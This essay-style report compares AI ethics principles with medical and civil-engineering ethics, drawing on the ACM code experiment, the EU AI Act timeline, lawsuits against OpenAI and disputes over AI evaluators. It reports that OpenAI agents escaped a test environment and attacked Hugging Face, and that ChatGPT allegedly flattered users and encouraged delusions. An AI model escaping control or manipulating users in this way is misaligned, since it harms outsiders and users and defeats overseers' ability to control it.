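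The physicians disagreed a great deal. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. As a group, they gave autonomy more weight than justice or nonmaleficence, although the data for 14 of the 25 individuals were consistent with equal weights for all four principles.

This is better evidence than Page's about what doctors choose, but it does not show why they choose it. A doctor who always did what patients asked because she feared lawsuits would get a high score for autonomy. The weights also depend on how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled them, any two agreed only 59 per cent of the time, mostly because they differed over whether a principle was involved at all. To find out whether the principles affect conduct, researchers would need to compare similar doctors who had and had not learned them, which is difficult now that most medical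 schools teach medical ethics.

### An experiment with software engineers

Researchers can run that kind of comparison more easily with a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals recruited for having at least five years' experience.

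All participants read that they had just joined an imaginary company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations involving issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Most of the situations were based on questions developers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

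The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced their emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software to evade a test. This group included 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

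The experiment has several limits:

- The groups were small. In the situation about users' data, 59 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two options, against 46 per cent of the others. Chance could easily produce such a gap, but a real effect of that size could also have gone undetected.
- The comparison group had read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no appeal at all.
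- People said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

Seger could add that a few minutes with a code of ethics cannot test the influence of a professional culture, which takes years to develop. But fewer than half of the professionals in the study had heard of the ACM, the main professional body in their field, which is a discouraging sign about that culture.

Codes of ethics seem to have more effect in some other fields. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own experiment on one of those two, which studied business students.

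### Enforcement, scandals and practice

Enforcement may explain some of these mixed results. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of many earlier studies of unethical decisions at work in a meta-analysis. They found that it matters whether an organisation enforces its code, and that merely having one does little. Employers that enforce their codes probably also differ from others in other ways, such as whom they hire, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect. Still, the finding fits the ACM experiment, in which nobody could lose a job by ignoring the code.

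The Volkswagen case also suggests that misconduct often happens even when engineers know right from wrong. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at the company objected to the devices, but to management rather than to the authorities. Researchers have estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. The culture Seger wants might have led more engineers to object, but that would have changed the outcome only if managers had listened or someone had taken the objections outside the company.

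Recognising the Volkswagen story did seem to influence the students in the experiment. None of the 19 who recognised it said they would write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 said they would. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code of ethics. However, the students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. They may also have been deterred by the roughly $30 billion Volkswagen had paid, rather than by a belief that the software was wrong. Even so, medicine's principles also followed a notorious case, the Tuskegee syphilis study, which may have done more than the principles to change researchers' conduct.

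Engineering students can also practise using principles. In Jonathan Beever and Andrew Brightman's approach, called reflexive principlism, students specify and balance the principles in one engineering case after another and justify their conclusions, so that the process becomes a habit. This is closer to what Seger describes than reading a code once, and it teaches the techniques that Ferdman and Ratti find missing from AI ethics. But better reasoning in a classroom would not show that students will act better at work. A graduate who analysed test-evading software very well in class could still write it five years later because her manager insisted. To find out whether the training changes conduct, researchers would have to follow graduates into their jobs and compare them with engineers who had learned ethics in some other way.

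### Principles in instructions to coding agents

Much of this evidence assumes that a human developer makes the decisions, but many developers now delegate work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. *(No) Separation of Concerns* points out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data, whether to log personal information, and whether blind people can use a new screen. If a developer approves the work without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody made them deliberately. The paper leaves open whether developers who rely on agents become worse at noticing ethical problems. If they do, the cultural influence Seger describes will weaken, because it works through what people notice.

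Developers can write principles into the instructions that AI agents read. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 of these instruction files from 8,893 software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Statements related to ethics appeared in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability.

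This suggests that developers use some of the vocabulary of AI ethics in ordinary engineering, but it is weak evidence that they do so because of the principles. A developer may tell an agent to keep a record of its changes simply because records make faults easier to find. Gao also found that the statements mainly concern developers, maintainers and others involved in the work, whereas public guidelines are meant to protect users and society. Ebbesen and Pedersen's molecular biologists similarly tended to apply nonmaleficence to whatever was close to them.

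No one has tested whether agents follow these instructions. This should be easier to test in agents than in doctors, because researchers can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without a sentence about privacy, and compare the results. *(No) Separation of Concerns* advises teams to back up their instructions with checks and to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human.

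### Virtue and safety research

Some authors conclude from the history of bioethics that AI ethics needs something besides principles. In *Principles and Virtues in AI Ethics* (2024), Paul Scherz argues that principles are difficult to implement in everyday practice, fail to direct individuals, and often end in mere procedure. For example, a doctor may collect a signature without checking that the patient has understood. Scherz wants to complement principles with virtue, meaning settled dispositions to pursue good ends and act well in particular situations. An honest engineer, for instance, can avoid misleading customers without a rule for each way of doing so.

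Scherz expects this approach to work best in practices that already have a tradition of thinking about virtue, such as medicine and warfare. The approach is therefore more promising for doctors who use a diagnostic program than for the people who build the program. AI development has no such tradition, so Mittelstadt's difficulty applies here too. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski are sceptical about a similar proposal by Thilo Hagendorff. Training people in virtue takes a long time, and some philosophers doubt that character influences conduct as reliably as the proposal requires.

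Hallamaa and Kalliokoski prefer to start from the organisation. They think that AI ethics has put too much hope in better individuals and in rules, and they want to connect moral concerns with what organisations already have reason to care about. An AI application usually belongs to what they call a socio-technical system, which includes people, regulations and working habits as well as software. The results depend on how these parts interact, so good people who each follow their rules can still produce a bad outcome. For example, a bank's engineers might test a lending program carefully and its loan officers might review every rejection, but unfair rejections could go unnoticed because each group relies on the other to notice them.

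Safety researchers have long studied problems of this kind. They first blamed accidents on faulty machinery, and after the Second World War paid more attention to human error and to how people interact with machines. Disasters at nuclear and chemical plants in the 1980s led them to examine organisations. More recently they have studied whole systems, including what keeps a complex organisation working safely when conditions change. They developed their methods with companies, workers and officials, which may be why industry uses them. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also recommend impact assessment and theory of change, in which planners spell out how each step is supposed to lead to the result they want. Writing a theory of change would help anyone publishing AI principles, because they would have to say who is supposed to read the list and what those readers will do differently.

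Safety research has an advantage in not depending on everyone being virtuous or having the principles in mind. The bank, for example, can make one named person responsible for checking rejections for unfairness. But safety research needs a standard for what counts as a failure. Volkswagen's software reliably did what its makers intended, so an engineer who asked only whether it performed its task would have found little wrong. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski accept this when they say that keeping a system to its primary task is morally acceptable only if the task itself is ethically sound. Somebody still has to judge the task, and principles such as nonmaleficence and justice are one way to do it.

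## Whether AI development can acquire the duties and sanctions that medicine has

An engineer who decides that her company's software serves a bad purpose needs a way to act on that judgment. A doctor in her position has a recognised duty to her patient and could lose her licence if she goes along. Mittelstadt found little of either in AI development in 2019, but he conceded that principles might succeed there if the law imposed such duties and sanctions. Governments have had seven years since then to pass such laws. Civil engineering is also a useful comparison, because civil engineers have duties and sanctions much like a doctor's but no patients.

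### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known plan for giving technology companies duties like a doctor's comes from the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. American law can stop a doctor from revealing a patient's secrets, although a stranger who overheard the same secrets might have a constitutional right to repeat them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) argued that online companies are more like the doctor than the stranger, because users have to trust them with sensitive information. He called such companies information fiduciaries and thought they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

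Loyalty is the most demanding of these duties. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every night about his divorce. A loyal company would not use what he says to choose advertisements for him, or design the chatbot to keep him talking when he would be better off calling his brother.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must serve the corporation and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, shareholders gain whenever users stay longer and disclose more, so directors who put users first would be neglecting shareholders. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen contrasted such companies with doctors, who may be tempted to order a profitable test but do not usually earn their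 living by studying their patients' weaknesses for advertisers.

Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, also fear that Balkin's model would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms. Legislators might declare the companies loyal and then give up on stronger regulation. Mittelstadt has the same worry about companies' ethical principles.

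The shareholder objection has a fairly good answer, and *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defends Balkin's model against it. Directors may not break the law to raise profits. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply with it as they do with minimum wage law, and shareholders would have no right to complain. Many fund managers are companies with shareholders, yet they owe fiduciary duties to the people whose money they invest. Khan and Pozen's objection about incentives is stronger. A fund manager can be loyal and still make a profit, but a company that profits from its users' lack of self-control would have to change its business, and would probably interpret the duty as narrowly as it could.

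The objection also fits the leading AI companies less well than it fitted Facebook in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The directors can therefore sometimes put users first, but they have no duty of loyalty to them. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a user whom the company has betrayed has no claim under this requirement.

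Even a strict duty of loyalty to users would not protect a prisoner assessed by parole software, because he is not its user. Engineers have a duty that covers people like him.

### Civil engineers and the public

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", which ranks the public above the client. If a client wants a cheaper beam that may not hold, the engineer should refuse. If the client overrules her and endangers lives, she must notify the client and any other appropriate authority.

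American states enforce this duty through licences. A licensed engineer who seals the plans for a building takes responsibility for them. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to how the walkways hung had doubled the load on some of their supports, and the engineers had approved it without calculating the effect. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. One had left the detailed work to the other, but his seal was on the drawings.

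The engineer's seal also addresses Mittelstadt's worry that faults are hard to trace in the work of large teams. Large teams also build hotels, but the seal establishes in advance which engineer must answer for the design, so that engineer has a strong reason to check everyone else's work.

Mittelstadt could not tell from medicine alone which of its four features matter most, but civil engineering also helps to show this. A civil engineer works for a developer or a government rather than a patient, and the people who would die in a collapse usually had no part in the contract. Yet her profession has made public safety an obligation that engineers take seriously. It has detailed norms, reliable methods and real sanctions, so these three may be enough without a common aim.

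The comparison is a little too favorable to civil engineering, because a hotel's owner also wants the hotel to stay up, whereas an insurer may profit from an unfair premium. Still, Mittelstadt's objection seems to hold for AI and mostly not for civil engineering, mainly because the two occupations differ in what they have built to support their principles.

Not all engineers need a licence. In most American states, engineers who design products as a manufacturer's employees can work without one, including those who write software for a car company.

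Some engineers tried to change this for software. Members of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) spent nearly 27 months promoting a licence for people who work on critical systems such as emergency dispatching and power grids. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered the exam in 2013. Five sittings attracted 81 candidates, and only 19 people registered for the one in April 2018. The council discontinued the exam after April 2019, a few months before Mittelstadt's paper appeared. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the exam's developers had included the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas licensing board, so it had official support.

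IEEE-USA attributes part of the failure to the requirement that candidates first pass a general exam in the fundamentals of engineering, which many competent software engineers had never studied. But a larger reason was probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Doctors take their exams because practising medicine without a licence is a crime. The failure of the software exam therefore shows that few developers wanted an optional credential, but it is weak evidence about whether a compulsory one would work.

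A compulsory licence would raise the problem of what its holder should certify. A structural engineer calculates the loads on a beam and compares the result with a building code. Nobody can do a similar calculation to show that a general chatbot will never encourage a suicidal user. For a program that prices insurance, an engineer could at least certify that she had measured its errors for each group of applicants and found them below a published limit. Licensing is therefore more practical for narrow, high-risk systems, where Mittelstadt proposed to start.

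### Véliz on codes, committees and autonomy

The philosopher Carissa Véliz also took medicine as a model in 2019, but she was more interested in borrowing its institutions. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, she recommends ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy, which she considers key to the development of medical ethics. She thought the first experiments in digital ethics had, perhaps unsurprisingly, misfired. She wanted to build the institutions whose absence gave Mittelstadt reason to doubt the principles.

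Codes are the easiest of the three to copy, and computing already had several. Adopting ethics committees would change more, because in medicine they can block research. Under American rules, a committee must approve most government-funded research on human subjects before it begins. The committee can demand changes or refuse, and at least one member must come from outside the institution. By contrast, the outside advisory council on AI that Google announced in 2019 had no power to stop a product, and Google dissolved it about a week later, after protests over its membership.

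AI companies now often let outside evaluators test their models before release. These evaluators know far more about AI than a hospital committee would, but the company usually decides how much they see and whether to release the model despite their findings. An evaluator who could block a release, as a research ethics committee can block a study, would be much closer to what medicine has.

Respect for autonomy depends partly on design. Someone who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms lacks the comprehension that the Belmont Report requires, and the company knows this. It could ask a short, clear question when the answer matters, such as before it uses a conversation about depression to train its next model. This would take little work, though fewer people would probably agree.

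### Which parts of the EU's AI Act apply

The EU's AI Act was the most ambitious attempt to give AI developers legal duties, but its most relevant provisions do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems and added some new prohibitions. The main dates are now as follows:

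| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, for example on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as documenting them |
| 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking for older systems, and two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing |
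| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The new bans cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the two dates for marking. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the office among the omnibus's changes.

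The postponement matters for the comparison with medicine because it delays the high-risk duties, which would protect people in a patient's position. These duties cover software that prices health insurance, so they would benefit the applicant with a chronic illness in the kind of case Mittelstadt discusses. The software's maker will have to manage risks, examine the training data, keep records and enable a person to oversee the system. These duties turn several of the European expert group's requirements into law, the clearest example so far of AI principles taking effect through legislation. But the applicant must wait until December 2027, sixteen months longer than under the original Act.

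Even then, the Act will regulate companies rather than people. Most makers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and no developer will need a licence. An engineer who knowingly signs off a discriminatory system might cost her employer a large fine and still be free to take a similar job.

The EU has also revised its product liability law to treat software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules. The rules will make it easier for people injured by defective software to claim compensation, as patients can through malpractice suits, but they do not cover an applicant who was only given an unfair price.

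### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The United States has no comparable federal law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. State attorneys general have used older laws instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits on 14 October.

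*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same week.

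The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that these models share human values. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the dispute.

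Much of the conduct the states allege is disloyal. They say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Balkin's duty of loyalty would address this directly. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits are based on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Deception is often the easiest charge to prove under such laws, so a company may reduce its legal risk by warning users more honestly about a product that is still bad for them, whereas a doctor who warns a patient that she will neglect him still has a duty to care for him.

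California's suit, filed on 16 November, also concerns harm to people who don't use OpenAI's products. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls this a public nuisance, a legal category long used against problems such as pollution. The category suits the case because the victims of an escaped agent, like a factory's neighbours, may never have bought anything from the company.

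Véliz's committees would also be most useful for this kind of experiment. Researchers wanted to test something dangerous, and outsiders who had not consented bore part of the risk. A committee with the power to refuse permission could have asked how the researchers knew the agents would stay inside.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit seems to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". A doctor can make a similar defence by showing that competent colleagues would have done the same. This works in medicine because the profession's standard of care is independent of any one hospital. If every AI company loses control of its agents, the problem may be hard, or the whole industry may be careless. Courts have no established standard for deciding which is true and may have to create one.

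These cases suggest that a company now takes a risk if it ignores the principles it publishes, because its commitments can become evidence against it. Mittelstadt thought there was no such risk. The eight states treat OpenAI's public pledges, such as one to devote more computing power to safety research, as part of a false appearance of safety. California accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

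But specific promises are easier to enforce than principles. American courts often dismiss vague boasts as sales talk, so "we benefit humanity" is legally safer for a company than "we monitor every test". Companies might respond by promising less, but a California law, SB 53, partly prevents that. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, although each developer still writes most of the rules it has to follow. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

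The Federal Trade Commission has also started to investigate. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, over possible violations of consumer protection law. Unlike voluntary principles, a subpoena can force a company to disclose what it knew, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

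### Evaluators without licences

Congress has also been considering whether to license the people who check AI models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would have independent evaluators assess the leading companies' models and practices. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

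Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicts that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. This seems likely, because a company that can choose among ten evaluators has little reason to hire the strictest, even if nobody offers a bonus for a favourable report. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, provides for standards and licensing.

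Anthropic's draft would also make it hard to act on a bad report. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A medical board can suspend a doctor who is a danger to her next patient, and she can appeal to a court afterwards.

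Anthropic has reason to prefer a court, because a government that can block a model on its own authority could use this power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim says the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. Doctors also have a right to a hearing. But the draft goes beyond protecting companies from arbitrary decisions. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

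Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as its provisions on companies' security. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company's spokesperson had earlier described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

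The debate has moved from the people who build a system to the people who inspect it, and neither the draft nor the criticism of it is about licensing developers. This is like licensing building inspectors but not architects. Inspection can still do a great deal, but inspectors usually arrive late and depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

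Those people take a risk if they speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

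The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

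Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Hospitals also dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and sometimes they should. But a doctor who says she was only doing her job can point to duties her employer did not write, and a licensing board or court can judge her conduct against them. An AI safety researcher has no such duties to point to, so if OpenAI says a conversation with an evaluator broke its policy and the researcher says safety work required it, they have no shared professional standard to consult.

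The law gives her some protection. SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It has two important limits:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices the danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with power to deal with the problem. A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list.

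Under SB 53, a catastrophic danger means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that a chatbot does to lonely users one at a time would not meet that threshold, even if a researcher reported it. Protection in the EU is broader in this respect, because a general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. American federal law protects people who report particular wrongs, such as securities fraud, but many of the things that worry safety researchers do not violate such laws.

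Engineers' codes are a better model for AI development than whistleblower law. They require engineers to notify an authority when somebody overrules their judgment and endangers life, whereas whistleblower law treats such a report as an exceptional act that the employee has to justify afterwards. An AI company could adopt the engineers' rule by naming in advance which outside bodies its safety staff may contact and what kinds of information they may share.

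### Which of the four differences have narrowed

Medicine, civil engineering and AI development now compare as follows:

| | Medicine | Licensed civil engineering | AI development in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first | The patient's | The public's, where safety is concerned | No general rule |
| Norms | Detailed codes and a standard of care | Building codes and a duty to the public | Short professional codes and companies' own frameworks |
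| Methods | Consent procedures, ethics committees, precedents | Calculations that other engineers can check | Many tests, but little agreement on what counts as a pass |
| Sanctions | Malpractice suits and loss of licence | Negligence suits and loss of licence | Some fines and lawsuits against companies, but no licence to lose |

Accountability has changed most. A company that ignores its principles now risks fines in Europe and lawsuits in many American states. Individual developers still answer mainly to their employers. The lack of sanctions on individuals may matter less than it seems, since Mittelstadt himself wanted AI ethics to pay more attention to organisations. Some of the change is uncertain because courts could reject the states' claims and legislators could postpone the high-risk duties again.

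The difference in norms between medicine and AI development has narrowed slightly, because AI companies now have written safety frameworks and California can enforce them. But each company writes its own promises, so they are not a professional standard. The dispute at OpenAI shows that employers and safety researchers are far from agreeing on what the researchers' job is.

AI companies and their users still largely lack the common aim that doctors and patients share. No general law requires an AI company to put its users first, so the states suing OpenAI have had to argue deception. The example of civil engineering suggests that this matters less than Mittelstadt thought, because legislators can require companies to protect the public even if companies and the public have different aims.

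Finding methods to judge whether AI is safe may then be harder than imposing legal duties on its developers. Missouri could punish the engineers of the Kansas City hotel because any competent colleague could repeat the calculation and see that the supports were too weak. A legislature can order a company to test its chatbot before release, but it can't specify which results would show that the chatbot is safe.
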